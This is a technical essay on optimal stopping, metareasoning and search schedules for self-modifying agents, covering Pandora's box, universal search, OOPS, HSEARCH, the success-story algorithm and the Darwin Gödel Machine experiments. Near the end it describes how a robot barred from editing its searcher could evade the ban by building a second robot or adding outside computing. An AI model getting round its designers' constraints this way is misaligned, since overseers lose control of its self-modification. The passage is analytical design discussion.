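An agent that follows this rule from scratch needs five searches on average to find a program above 0.8. The searches cost 0.1 and the program's average quality is 0.9, so the net result is 0.8, the same as the threshold. *Applications*, a chapter on optimal stopping, shows that the number z that solves the equation is also the expected net result of the best search. Lowering the cost per search raises z slowly. At a quarter of the cost, 0.005, z is only 0.9.

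The rule looks only one search ahead, which is enough here because b never falls and c never changes. Once a single search isn't worthwhile, no later one will be. Any plan for several more searches would then end with a search whose average gain is less than c. The agent could improve the plan by dropping that search, then the one before it, until none were left. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls a problem "monotone" if, once the one-step rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met whatever happens next. In a monotone problem with a limited number of steps, the one-step rule is optimal. Problems with no step limit need extra conditions. This problem meets them, but the EverBetter Wine problem doesn't, and it has no best stopping time.

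### Searches that differ

An agent may have several different places to search. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this version of the problem, using the example of Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each box has its own opening fee, delay and distribution of rewards, and the rewards are independent. Pandora may open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but can keep only one reward.

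Each box gets its own reservation value. Let β be what a reward is worth today if it arrives only when the box's delay is over. Then z solves

c = β · E[max(X − z, 0)] − (1 − β) · z,

which is the earlier equation when there is no delay and β = 1. Pandora should open the box with the highest z first, and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the z of every closed box. She can calculate each z without looking at the other boxes.

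The best search order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and will save either 100 or 55, with even odds. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The discount rate is 10% per period. The firm should develop omega first because its reservation value is 58.0, against 55.8 for alpha, even though alpha is cheaper and faster and has a higher average saving and a better worst case. Starting with omega gives an expected net present value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha.

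If omega succeeds, the firm never has to pay for alpha. If alpha comes first and saves only 55, the firm will still want to try omega. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains a similar example by noting that opening the less attractive box first gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

For a box that contains R with probability p and is otherwise empty, with no delay, the formula simplifies to z = R − c/p. Suppose two lines of research each have an expected net gain of 10, but one succeeds half the time and the other a tenth of the time. Their reservation values are 20 and 100, so the agent should try the less likely one first. The distribution of rewards below z doesn't affect z, because Pandora can ignore a bad reward. Self-replacement differs here, since a bad program that is already running may be hard to ignore.

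Weitzman warned that the rule can fail when rewards are correlated, when the searcher earns something before the search is over, or when time is short. For example, if the firm had time for only one technology, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 on its own, compared with 19.7 for omega.

### Ten periods to search or act

Now suppose the agent has a deadline, and the only downside of searching is lost working time. In each period it either draws a new program, whose quality is uniform on 0 to 1, or runs its best program so far and earns a reward equal to that program's quality. There are n periods left and the best program has quality b.

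Running that program to the end earns nb. If the agent draws once more and then runs the better of the two, it has n − 1 working periods. The better one has an average quality of (1 + b²)/2: the draw falls below b with probability b, leaving b, and otherwise averages (1 + b)/2. So the agent should search if

(n − 1)(1 + b²)/2 > nb.

The two sides are equal when b = (n − √(2n − 1))/(n − 1). This threshold is about 0.63 with ten periods left, 0.38 with three and 0.27 with two. Searching in the last period is pointless because no time remains to use the result.

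Here too, the agent only needs to look one step ahead. The threshold falls as the deadline approaches, while b can only rise, so once searching stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. The agent also gains nothing by working first and searching later, because searching first would let it do the same work with the better of the old and new programs.

Suppose the first draw is 0.55. With nine periods left, the threshold is 0.61, so the agent searches again. It draws 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.2. With six periods left, the threshold has fallen to 0.54, so the agent goes back to its first program and earns 6 · 0.55 = 3.3. It would have earned 4.95 by running that program from the start, but it couldn't have known that the next three draws would all be lower.

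An agent that starts with nothing and follows the thresholds can expect about 6.06 points over the ten periods, compared with 4.5 if it stops after one draw.

People seem able to learn something close to this. In *Simple Threshold Rules Solve Explore/Exploit Trade-offs in a Resource Accumulation Search Task*, Sang, Todd and colleagues (2020) gave volunteers a card game in which they could keep exploiting a resource without using it up. With experience, the volunteers switched from searching to exploiting at about the right time and came close to the best possible performance.

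### Losing old options

The agent in the last example went back to a program it had passed over three draws earlier. A self-modifying agent can't always do that, because a swap may overwrite the old program, or a candidate may no longer fit the agent's data by the time the agent returns to it.

Without a deadline, and with a fixed cost per search, being able to go back to an earlier option makes no difference. *Applications* shows that the best rule then never does so, because the reservation value stays the same and any option that was below it before is still below it.

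As a deadline approaches, the agent should accept worse programs, so one it passed over earlier can become worth running. Suppose instead that the agent in the ten-period case must either commit permanently to each program when it finds it or lose it. Let W be the expected value of searching with n periods left and nothing to fall back on. The agent should accept a program of quality q if nq is at least W. Working backwards from the last period gives somewhat lower thresholds than when the agent can return to earlier programs.

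| Periods left | Threshold if old programs remain available | Threshold if they are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The expected total drops only from about 6.06 to 6.05, so losing old programs does little harm here, provided the agent measures quality exactly. If its tests are unreliable, losing them does more harm, because the agent can't return to the old program after a bad swap.

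An agent may also be able to return to an earlier offer at a cost. *Optimal stopping problem with recall cost* (1999) found that the best rule can then have two critical values. For some current offers, the agent should continue only if its best earlier offer lies between them. Presumably an earlier offer above that range is good enough to pay to recall immediately, while one below it is too poor to be a useful fallback, so the agent takes the current offer.

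### Not knowing how good the searcher is

All these thresholds depend on the distribution of candidates, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said the swapping rule doesn't provide. If the agent has to learn the distribution as it goes, each draw gives it both a candidate program and information about the searcher.

Searches again cost 0.02 each, with no deadline. Suppose the searcher is equally likely to be good, with candidates uniform on 0 to 1, or poor, with candidates uniform on 0 to 0.5. The reservation value would be 0.8 for a good searcher and 0.36 for a poor one. After k draws that are all below 0.5, the probability that the searcher is good is 1/(1 + 2^k).

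After three such draws, the probability that the searcher is good is 1/9. If the best program so far has quality 0.45, one more draw will improve it by 0.019 on average. That is less than the draw's cost of 0.02, so an agent following the one-step rule would stop. Stopping would be a mistake, because the next draw has a 1/18 chance of exceeding 0.5. The agent would then know that its searcher is good and continue until it found a program above 0.8. Including the value of those later searches, the next draw is worth about 0.004 more than it costs. After a fourth low draw, the agent should stop.

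But if the fourth draw had been 0.6, the agent would have kept searching. It accepts 0.45 in one case and turns down 0.6 in the other, so no fixed threshold describes its behaviour. When an agent has to learn about its searcher, bad results may make it give up and good results may make it continue.

Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules, even when the options differ. But the agent would first have to establish that its own learning rule belongs to that class, and it would still need a source for its initial beliefs.

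### Candidates that change the search

Accepting a job offer or opening a closed box doesn't change the searcher. Switching to a candidate program may end the search, leave it unchanged or improve it, and you can't tell which from the program's own quality.

Suppose an agent with ten periods left and a current program of quality 0.3 finds a candidate that it must either install now or discard. Installing any program it finds later will leave its searcher intact. If the agent discards the candidate, its expected total is about 6.06, nearly all of which comes from programs it hasn't found yet. The frozen value of its current program, meaning the total from running it for all ten periods without searching, is only 3.

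A candidate that keeps the searcher is worth installing if its quality is above 0.3, because the agent can go on searching from a better starting point. A candidate that ends all search is worth only ten times its own quality, so it should be installed only if its quality is above about 0.61. A plain meliorizer would accept either kind above 0.3. If it accepted a search-ending program of quality 0.31, it would get 3.1 points and give up almost half of what it could have expected from continuing to search.

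| Choice with ten periods left | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Install a program of quality 0.6 that ends all search | 6.00 |
| Discard it and keep searching | 6.06 |
| Install a program of quality 0.6 that keeps the searcher | 6.14 |
| Install a program of quality 0 that draws two candidates per period | 6.94 |

The program in the last row is useless at the task itself, so a comparison of current performance would rank it last. It is still the best choice because it finds good programs much faster.

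With two periods left, these differences disappear. The threshold is then 0.27, so an agent whose program has quality 0.3 should accept any better program, whether or not that program ends the search.

If the agent can store the search-ending program for later, as the sorting robot could, it can keep searching with 0.6 to fall back on. This is worth 6.14, the same as installing the version that keeps the searcher, because the best plan here finishes all its searching before starting work.

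Trying a candidate might also wreck the agent. Weitzman notes in passing that 1 − β can stand for the probability that opening a box causes a catastrophe, wiping out all rewards and ending the search. With candidates uniform on 0 to 1 and a search cost of 0.02, a 1% risk of catastrophe lowers the reservation value from 0.8 to 0.76, and a 5% risk lowers it to 0.67. An agent that must run candidates to test them should therefore accept a lower value than one that can test them safely.

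In a milder case, an accident stops further progress but leaves earlier gains intact. Weitzman models this as a gold-mining problem in which each mine holds an amount G of gold, and digging it out breaks the only mining machine with probability q. It is best to dig the mine with the highest G/q first. For a self-modifying agent, G could be the lasting gain from a change and q the chance that it disables the searcher. A change worth 3 points with a 1% risk has a ratio of 300, and one worth 10 points with a 5% risk has a ratio of 200. The agent should make the smaller, safer change first, which brings 12.9 points on average instead of 12.85. The difference is small here but would be larger with a long list of risky changes.

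### Treating computation as an action

So far each search has produced a finished candidate of known quality. Usually the agent must also decide how much to test a candidate, or how long to think about a choice. Rational metareasoning treats each such computation as an action. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the cost of computing, and the agent should stop when no computation has positive value.

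The idea goes back at least to 1968, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed it for controlling search in computer chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed a general theory. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they derived a formula for the value of one step of search in a game, assuming it would be the last. They showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions.

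*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows what goes wrong when an agent values computations one at a time. In its model, an agent can run as many simulations as it likes before choosing an option. The agent's result is the expected utility of the option it picks, minus an amount c for each simulation.

Suppose an agent's current program is known to succeed 70% of the time, and a candidate's success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. After s successes in n simulated trials, the agent's estimate of the candidate's rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate is 50% before any trials, and one success would raise it to 67%. That is still below 70%, so a single trial can't change the agent's decision and has no value. An agent that judges one trial at a time will therefore keep its current program without testing the candidate, however little time each trial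 takes.

Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 75%, and the swap would then gain 0.05. This happens with probability 1/3, so the plan gains 0.0167 on average. The agent needs the second trial only if the first succeeds, so at 0.005 per trial the plan costs 0.0075 on average. This is less than the average gain, so the agent should start testing.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-at-a-time rule calls for another computation, the best policy also computes, so the rule can only err by stopping too early. An agent can trust the rule when it calls for stopping if it would also do so in every situation that further computation could lead to, which is the same test as for monotone problems. The ten-period case passes this test, and the untested candidate fails it.

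This makes the one-at-a-time rule especially bad at judging large changes. One test may be enough to show that a small adjustment to a program helps, but a new kind of searcher may need hundreds of tests before the agent has any reason to switch to it. The rule will therefore tend to favour small adjustments regardless of their merits.

An agent can do better by planning any number of computations ahead for one option at a time, which Hay and colleagues call the "blinkered" policy. In tests with 25 options, this did much better than the policy that looks only one simulation ahead, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. For the untested candidate above, they also prove an upper limit of 0.7 · 0.3/0.005 − 3 = 39 trials, so the agent doesn't have to consider longer plans.

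More generally, under the best policy, the agent's expected spending on computing never exceeds the value of perfect information, though its actual spending may if it is unlucky. If the evidence keeps returning to an even balance, the agent keeps facing the same decision, and the money it has already spent is no reason to stop. Very long runs of this kind are possible but extremely unlikely.

The group also tested a stopping rule in Go. They modified the program Pachi to choose its simulations by an upper estimate of their value, stop when no further simulation seemed worthwhile, and save the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small 9-by-9 board, this version won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard method. The advantage was smaller with very few or very many simulations. Since the new version also chose its simulations differently,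 the 64% doesn't measure the benefit of stopping alone.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. An agent deciding whether to search must first decide whether making that decision is worth the time, then whether this second decision is worth the time, and so on without end.

The ten-period case shows that this can matter in practice. An agent that doesn't know the thresholds could draw two programs and run the better one, which earns 8 · 2/3 = 5.33 points on average. No other fixed number of draws earns more. With the right thresholds, the agent would expect 6.06. But if working them out takes a whole period, it has only nine left, and the best it can expect is 5.29. This is slightly less than it would expect from just drawing two programs, but it would have to do the calculation to find that out.

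The regress matters little in this case. Perfect thresholds are worth at most 0.73 points more than the simple rule, so an agent that uses the simple rule can't lose more than that by not deliberating, however many further levels of deliberation it skips. But the limit is small only because the simple rule is good, and an agent without a decent rule may lose a lot by not deliberating.

Good defined "Type II rationality" as choosing optimally what to compute before acting. This doesn't end the regress, because making that choice also takes time. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), finding the best sequence of computations is intractable in general, but some metareasoning can do better than none and better than attempting to do it perfectly. For an untested candidate like the one above, Hay and colleagues show that the time needed to work out the best policy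 grows with 1/c². They recommend working it out when simulations need a lot of resources or the decision is critical.

Another solution is to do the thinking in advance. A designer can derive the formula for the ten-period thresholds once, and every agent that uses it then needs only a square root and a division. When no formula exists, an agent can learn a policy from practice. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) trained a system to estimate which computations were worthwhile. It performed close to optimally when deciding when to stop computing, how to divide computation among options, and how to plan. It was also useful in a simulated emergency, even counting the time it spent on metareasoning.

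Preparing a policy for when to stop searching works best when the agent will face many similar decisions. A swap to a new kind of program may have no close precedent, and it may change how long computations take, which the policy depends on. If an agent learns its policy on slow hardware and then makes itself ten times faster, its successor might stop searching far too early.

A Gödel machine also doesn't avoid the regress. Until it proves that some rewrite is worthwhile, it searches in the order its designers gave it. They have to choose that order, and the share of time spent searching, before the machine can prove anything about either choice.

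## Schedules that divide time between searching and acting

A schedule is a rule that divides computing time, either between an agent's searcher and its acting policy or among candidate programs. It can limit the time spent on a search even if nobody knows what the search will find. Suppose a designer has two planning methods and can't tell which will be faster on a new problem. Running them side by side, with half the time for each, takes at most about twice as long as running only the faster one. Schmidhuber gives this example in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* and presumes that people used the trick long before anyone published a theory of it.

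The trick also works for an endless list of programs. One schedule gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, credits this schedule to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Program 10 gets one step in 1,024. If it can solve the problem in 1,000 steps, the schedule reaches the solution after about a million steps, and nobody has to guess beforehand which program to run.

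### Universal search

Leonid Levin's 1973 universal search gives more time to programs that look more promising in advance, as measured by a probability P(w) that the designer assigns to each program w. Shorter programs usually get higher probabilities. The Gödel machine's initial searcher applies this method to proof techniques, the short programs that write its proofs. In each phase i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it runs every technique w for which P(w) is at least 2^−i, for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. After each run, it erases whatever the technique wrote in temporary storage.

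Suppose P(w) = 1/8 and w needs 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem. It first runs in phase 3, for a single step. Its allowance doubles with each phase, to 512 steps in phase 12 and 1,024 in phase 13, so it succeeds in phase 13. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all thirteen phases together take at most

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 8,192 = 16,382 steps.

Erasing may roughly double this.

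The searcher restarts every technique from the beginning in each phase, but about half of all the steps fall in the last phase, which limits the waste. A schedule that gave w exactly an eighth of the time, with no restarts, would need 8,000 steps, so universal search takes about twice as long here. In an unlucky case it takes almost four times as long. For example, if w needed 1,025 steps, it would slightly exceed the limit in phase 13 and finish only in phase 14, and the total could reach 32,766.

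The method requires the probabilities P(w), but not an estimate of how much an improvement would be worth or how likely one is to exist. The choice of P(w) can greatly affect how long the search takes. Suppose a language has 50 equally likely instructions, and the right technique is a string of 10. Its probability is 1/50^10, or about 1 in 10^17. Even if the technique takes only 1,000 steps to run, a machine that runs a billion steps a second could search for thousands of years before finding it.

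Schmidhuber proves that this search has the optimal order of complexity. If some technique w needs f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant times f(k). The constant is roughly 1/P(w), and theorists often ignore it because it doesn't grow with k. He says the constants in universal search are typically far larger than 10^1000.

The method can still be practical with a small, well-chosen set of instructions. In a 1996 paper, Marco Wiering and Schmidhuber used universal search to solve mazes where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. These mazes had many more states and obstacles than those solved in earlier work, according to the paper's abstract, which is reproduced in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming.

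### Building on earlier successes

Universal search starts from scratch on every problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) handles a sequence of tasks and saves each successful program in storage that later programs can read, copy and call but can't alter. On a new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful program and half on programs that don't. Both halves use universal search, with a time limit that doubles until one of them succeeds.

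In one half, a program that extends the latest successful one is tested only on the new task, because its opening part already solves the earlier ones. In the other half, a fresh program has to solve every task so far, if the aim is one program that solves them all.

Schmidhuber calls a searcher n-bias-optimal if it always finds a solution within n · t/P steps, where P is the probability of some program that solves the task and t is the time needed to run and test it. He calculates that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, apart from some hardware-dependent overhead. OOPS spends half its time on the other kind of program, repeatedly doubles its time limit, and undoes each tested program's changes to storage, and he counts a factor of 2 for each. A program with P = 1/8 and t = 1,000 would then take at most 64,000 steps to find. The factor of 8 seems slightly too low, since doubling alone can multiply the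 time by almost 4 in the unlucky case above, which would bring the worst-case factor close to 16.

OOPS can gain far more than 16. A solution that would be long and improbable on its own may need only a few instructions if it can call a saved program, which can raise P enormously.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. After a week on a personal computer, the untrained system couldn't solve the puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then started it on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30. It found a general program for this in about 0.3 days. Within another two to three days, it found a ten-instruction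 program that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

The first three of those ten instructions raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier program, some of which the puzzle's solution also needed. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about a thousand times faster and that it would otherwise have taken several years. The result shows that a searcher can benefit from changing its own search, but he had helped it considerably by choosing the easier tasks himself and raising the probabilities of the instructions he expected to be useful. Within the easier set, the search found the general program for ones and twos from scratch, without any benefit from the earlier solutions.

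OOPS has no rule for when to stop searching, so even after it finds the best possible program for all its tasks, it can waste up to half its remaining time looking for a faster one. An agent that knew its reservation value could stop searching and save that time.

A Gödel machine can use OOPS too, by saving each proof technique that leads to a swap and spending half its later search time on extensions of the latest saved technique. This works only if the swap does not replace the searcher.

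### Running the best program while the search continues

Universal search is practical only when solutions are quick to check. Hutter's method, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, avoids this restriction by proving beforehand that a program is correct. It solves "well-defined" problems, which, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), are those whose solutions can be formally proved correct and whose running times have provable limits that are quick to calculate.

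The user supplies a program that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly, or some other exact definition. Three processes then run in parallel:

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It lists proofs in order of length and picks out any which shows that some program p always gives the right answer within a time limit t.
- Process B gets another 10%. A limit is a formula that depends on the input, so B calculates each one for the input at hand and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
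- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and chooses the program afresh before each run. When a program finishes, C prints the answer and everything stops.

Process C is a kind of meliorizer that compares proven limits. No swap can end the search, because the programs that C runs can't interfere with A or B. Each swap discards unfinished work, but each run is twice as long as the last, so the loss stays within a constant factor.

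Hutter proves that for any input x, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p.

Here p can be any program that is provably correct and provably finishes within t_p(x) steps, and nobody has to know p in advance. The time needed to calculate t_p(x) is time_tp(x), and the constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

C takes at most 4 · t_p(x) steps in total across its runs by the end of the first one long enough for p to finish. Because C gets 80% of the time, the factor is 4/0.8 = 5. With 96% for C and 2% each for A and B, the factor would drop to about 4.17, but both constants would be five times as large. Hutter writes that he couldn't get the factor below 4 + ε, where ε is any positive number. Schmidhuber gives 1 + ε, citing a 2002 personal communication from Hutter, while *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* still uses 5.

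Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster known method takes time that grows only as n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method existed whose time grew as n² · log n. If such a method exists, along with the necessary proof, HSEARCH already matches its speed to within a factor of 5, plus a constant.

The constant c_p is about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L², times a factor that Hutter leaves unspecified, where L is the length in bits of the shortest proof about p. If that factor is 1 and the proof is only 100 bits long, c_p is roughly 10^36 steps. A computer running a billion steps a second would need more than two billion times the age of the universe to finish them. If the same problem comes up again with new inputs, process A can continue where it left off, so the machine runs these steps only once.

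### Undoing changes that didn't pay

All three methods so far search for programs that solve a given problem. The success-story algorithm is for an agent that earns reward and changes its own policy throughout its life. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) aim to increase such an agent's average reward over a sequence of tasks.

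The algorithm undoes changes that weren't followed by a higher rate of reward. It runs at occasional checkpoints, whose timing can depend on the agent's policy, and measures the rate from each change up to the current checkpoint. A change therefore also gets credit for later improvements it made possible.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points an hour for 100 hours and then makes change A, which cuts its reward to 9. After 20 hours it makes change B, which A made possible, and then earns 14 an hour. At a checkpoint at hour 200, the agent has earned

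20 · 9 + 80 · 14 = 1,300 points

in the 100 hours since change A, or 13 an hour. Change A survives, although it lowered the reward at first. If the checkpoint had come at hour 120, just before change B, the algorithm would have undone A, and B might never have happened.

An agent that learns from success can need this kind of correction. An adaptive version of universal search raises the probability of any program that solves a problem. Schmidhuber points out that this can slow the search for a solution to the next problem, because the next solution may look quite different.

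In one experiment, learning programs that used the success-story algorithm improved only by modifying themselves. Schmidhuber reports that they solved a complex task in a partly hidden environment with far more possible states than most in the literature. This is evidence that the method can work on a substantial task, but it doesn't show how much undoing self-modifications contributed.

The algorithm can't determine whether a change caused the improvement that followed it. If a sorting robot makes a useless change just before the factory gets cleaner parts, the algorithm will keep the change. Because the policy influences the timing of checkpoints, a bad change could also delay the checkpoint that would have undone it.

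### What the guarantees are worth

| Method | How it divides its time | What it guarantees | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal search | By each program's probability | A solution within a constant factor of any program's time | The factor is roughly 1/P, which can be enormous |
| OOPS | Half to extensions of the latest success, half to fresh starts | A solution within about 8 · t/P steps, counting help from saved programs | The tasks must come in a useful order, and the environment must be resettable |
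| HSEARCH | 10% to proofs, 10% to time limits, 80% to the best program | At most 5 times the best provable time limit, plus further terms | The constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof |
| Success-story algorithm | Occasional checkpoints during normal operation | Every surviving change has so far preceded faster reward | It can't detect better changes that the agent missed |

HSEARCH replaces universal search's large multiplier with a large added constant, which is better for long enough computations, though they may have to be extremely long. For a program with a probability of 2^−50 and a correctness proof of 100 bits, universal search multiplies the running time by about 10^15, while HSEARCH adds roughly 10^36 steps. HSEARCH is therefore faster only if the program runs for more than about 10^21 steps, or nearly 30,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber writes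 that both methods may be regarded as academic exercises, and Hutter himself asks whether searching for the programs that are fastest in the long run typically produces programs that are slow on inputs of practical size.

The success-story algorithm has no such constants because it guarantees much less. It only compares an agent's recent reward with its earlier reward, and doesn't guarantee how close the agent is to the best it could do.

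### Only one life

Universal search can try a program, erase its effects and try the next. An agent that tries to maximize reward over its whole life can't test policies this way. As Schmidhuber points out, fully testing one policy would take the agent's entire life, leaving no time to test another or use the result.

Shorter tests favour policies that earn more early on. Suppose the machine in Schmidhuber's example, which spends 10 years building faster hardware, earns nothing during those years and twice as much per year afterwards as it did before. This plan would earn less than carrying on as before in any test shorter than 20 years, but 80% more in a test of 100 years.

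The agent's circumstances also change between tests. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes an agent that may open one of two boxes on each trial. On trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box contains 2^n. The left box is better on each of the first nine trials, so a searcher that judges policies by past results will choose "always open the left box". On trial 10, the right box contains 1,024 francs and the left only 1,000, but to switch in time, an agent must predict rewards it hasn't seen. Over 20 trials, an agent that always opens the left box gets 21,000 francs, while one that switches on trial 10 gets about 2.1 million.

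*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* treats every event in a system's life as unique, so the system has to learn from experiences it can't repeat. OOPS doesn't meet this requirement. It can plan a robot arm's movements in a simulation, where it can reset everything, but it loses its guarantee on a physical arm, where it can't.

The Gödel machine avoids the problem by using universal search only on proofs. Trying out a proof technique has no effect on the outside world, the machine can erase what the technique wrote, and checking a proof takes little time. The machine proves how a lifelong test would turn out instead of running it.

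Schmidhuber also outlines a schedule that needs no proofs. In each cycle, the agent first spends a fixed time using OOPS to improve a program that predicts what will happen. It then spends a fixed time using OOPS to search for a plan that does well according to those predictions, and takes the plan's next action. In principle, such an agent could notice the pattern in the two boxes. Schmidhuber leaves open whether this schedule is close to the best use of the agent's time, and inaccurate predictions can lead the agent to choose a bad plan.

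### A searcher that no swap can touch

In universal search and HSEARCH, the searcher is fixed, so the programs it finds can't slow it down, take away its time or delete it. A self-modifying agent with a fixed searcher would avoid the mistake in the asteroid example, because a program that never searches could take over the acting but couldn't end the search.

Giving the searcher a fixed share of time also limits how much work an agent loses by searching. If the sorting robot always gives its searcher a fifth of its processor time and the searcher never finds anything, the robot loses at most a fifth of what it could have sorted, provided its output rises no faster than its processor time. But if it deletes a searcher that would have made it ten times faster, it loses nine tenths of what it could have sorted from then on.

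The share of time spent searching can shrink without reaching zero. If the searcher gets a 1/√t share of hour t, it will have had about 200 hours after 10,000 hours, or 2% of the time, and about 2,000 hours after a million, or 0.2%. A search of any finite length will eventually finish, even as the share of time spent searching keeps falling. An agent with a short life gains less, since a discovery that needs 2,000 hours of searching would take more than a century.

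Schmidhuber's main argument for the Gödel machine's rewritable searcher is that a fixed searcher can never become faster. HSEARCH can never remove its constants, while a Gödel machine can if it proves that doing so is worthwhile. For example, it might try proof techniques in a different order. If the probability of the ten-instruction technique above rose to 1 in 1,000, a search that would have taken thousands of years would take a few thousandths of a second.

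HSEARCH would presumably have to reject a faster version of itself that used the same axioms, because it runs only programs that it can prove correct. Hutter notes that a formal proof of HSEARCH's correctness would also prove that its axioms are consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. This is the Löbian obstacle again, but it does less harm here because the old searcher keeps running.

A fixed searcher can still run better searchers as candidates. Li and Vitányi's simple schedule runs every program, including universal search. Hutter uses this to show that the schedule is slower than universal search by at most a constant factor, which he calls rather large.

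OOPS is a compromise that works better in practice. Its half-and-half schedule never changes, but each program it tests can change the probabilities of the instructions that may follow. The program that solved the Hanoi puzzle gained its thousandfold speed-up this way. A program that makes bad changes wastes only its own share of the time, because OOPS undoes them when it moves on to the next program.

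A rewritable searcher has no such protection. A Gödel machine with correct axioms will reduce its searcher's share of time or delete the searcher only when that is the better choice, as in the lever example, where a fixed searcher would forever take time away from pressing the lever. With wrong axioms, the machine may delete a searcher that it still needs.

A designer could also protect a small searcher from changes and let the agent rewrite a larger one. With 1% of the time instead of 20%, the small searcher would take 20 times as long to make the same discoveries. This would be a useful safeguard for an agent with a long life, but it would hardly help the robot with 1,000 hours of work left.

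Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object to bans on self-editing because an agent can build what it wants outside itself, and their objection applies to all these protections. Suppose the sorting robot may not alter its searcher, which takes a fifth of its processor time. It could build a second robot with no searcher and hand over the sorting. The original searcher would still run, as the rule requires, but nothing it found would affect the sorting. Or the robot could connect its arm to an extra computer with nine times the processing power of its own. The searcher would keep its fifth of the old processor, but its share of the total would fall to 2%.

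HSEARCH doesn't have this problem because its candidate programs only calculate answers and can't build anything. Extending the rule to outside machines would require defining which machines count as part of the agent, and a robot that orders a new conveyor belt is also building something outside itself. If the agent underestimates the value of waiting, it will have a reason to look for machines that the definition leaves out.

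## Experiments with self-modifying coding agents

Since 2025, several research groups have built self-modifying coding agents that test each change instead of proving that it helps. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions, tools such as a command line, and a procedure to follow. The agent rewrites the program while the model stays fixed. Rewriting a program is a coding task, so the same agent can be the acting policy when it solves test problems and the searcher when it works on its own code.

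A plain meliorizing agent judges a program by how well it performs now. These experiments let us compare an agent's current score with its capacity to improve, and the score seems to be a weak guide to that capacity. But most of the evidence comes from a handful of runs, and none of the main systems ever makes a swap it can't undo.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive

The best-known system is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It keeps an archive of the working agents it has produced, beginning with a simple one. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes how the archive grows:

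1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c). Here s is the parent's score, c is the number of children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).
2. It usually picks one of the tasks that the parent failed, again at random. OpenAI's model o1 reads the record of the failure and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change in a copy of its own code.
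4. The system tests the child on ten tasks, and on about 60 if it does well enough. Working children can become parents in later rounds.

The formula makes an agent more likely to become the next parent if it has a high score or few children. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children is about as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20% and has none. A plain meliorizer would have discarded the second agent, and so lost any descendants it might have had.

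The designers compared the full system with two reduced versions. In the first, the initial agent edits every descendant, so the editor never improves. The second has no archive, and each working child replaces its parent. The public logs contain one run of each version on each of two benchmarks, with up to 80 rounds per run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, the full system raised its best score from 20% to 50%. The version with the fixed editor reached 39%, and the version without an archive reached 23%.

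### Do better agents make better edits?

The designers attributed the lead over the fixed editor to compounding, in which better coding agents make better changes to themselves. Rong He found no sign of this in the logs. If anything, better agents' edits helped slightly less. For every 10 points higher a parent scored, its edits added 1.5 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Rong He measured each parent's quality on half of the tasks and the effect of the edit on the other half, so a lucky score couldn't distort both. The average gain from an edit also fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

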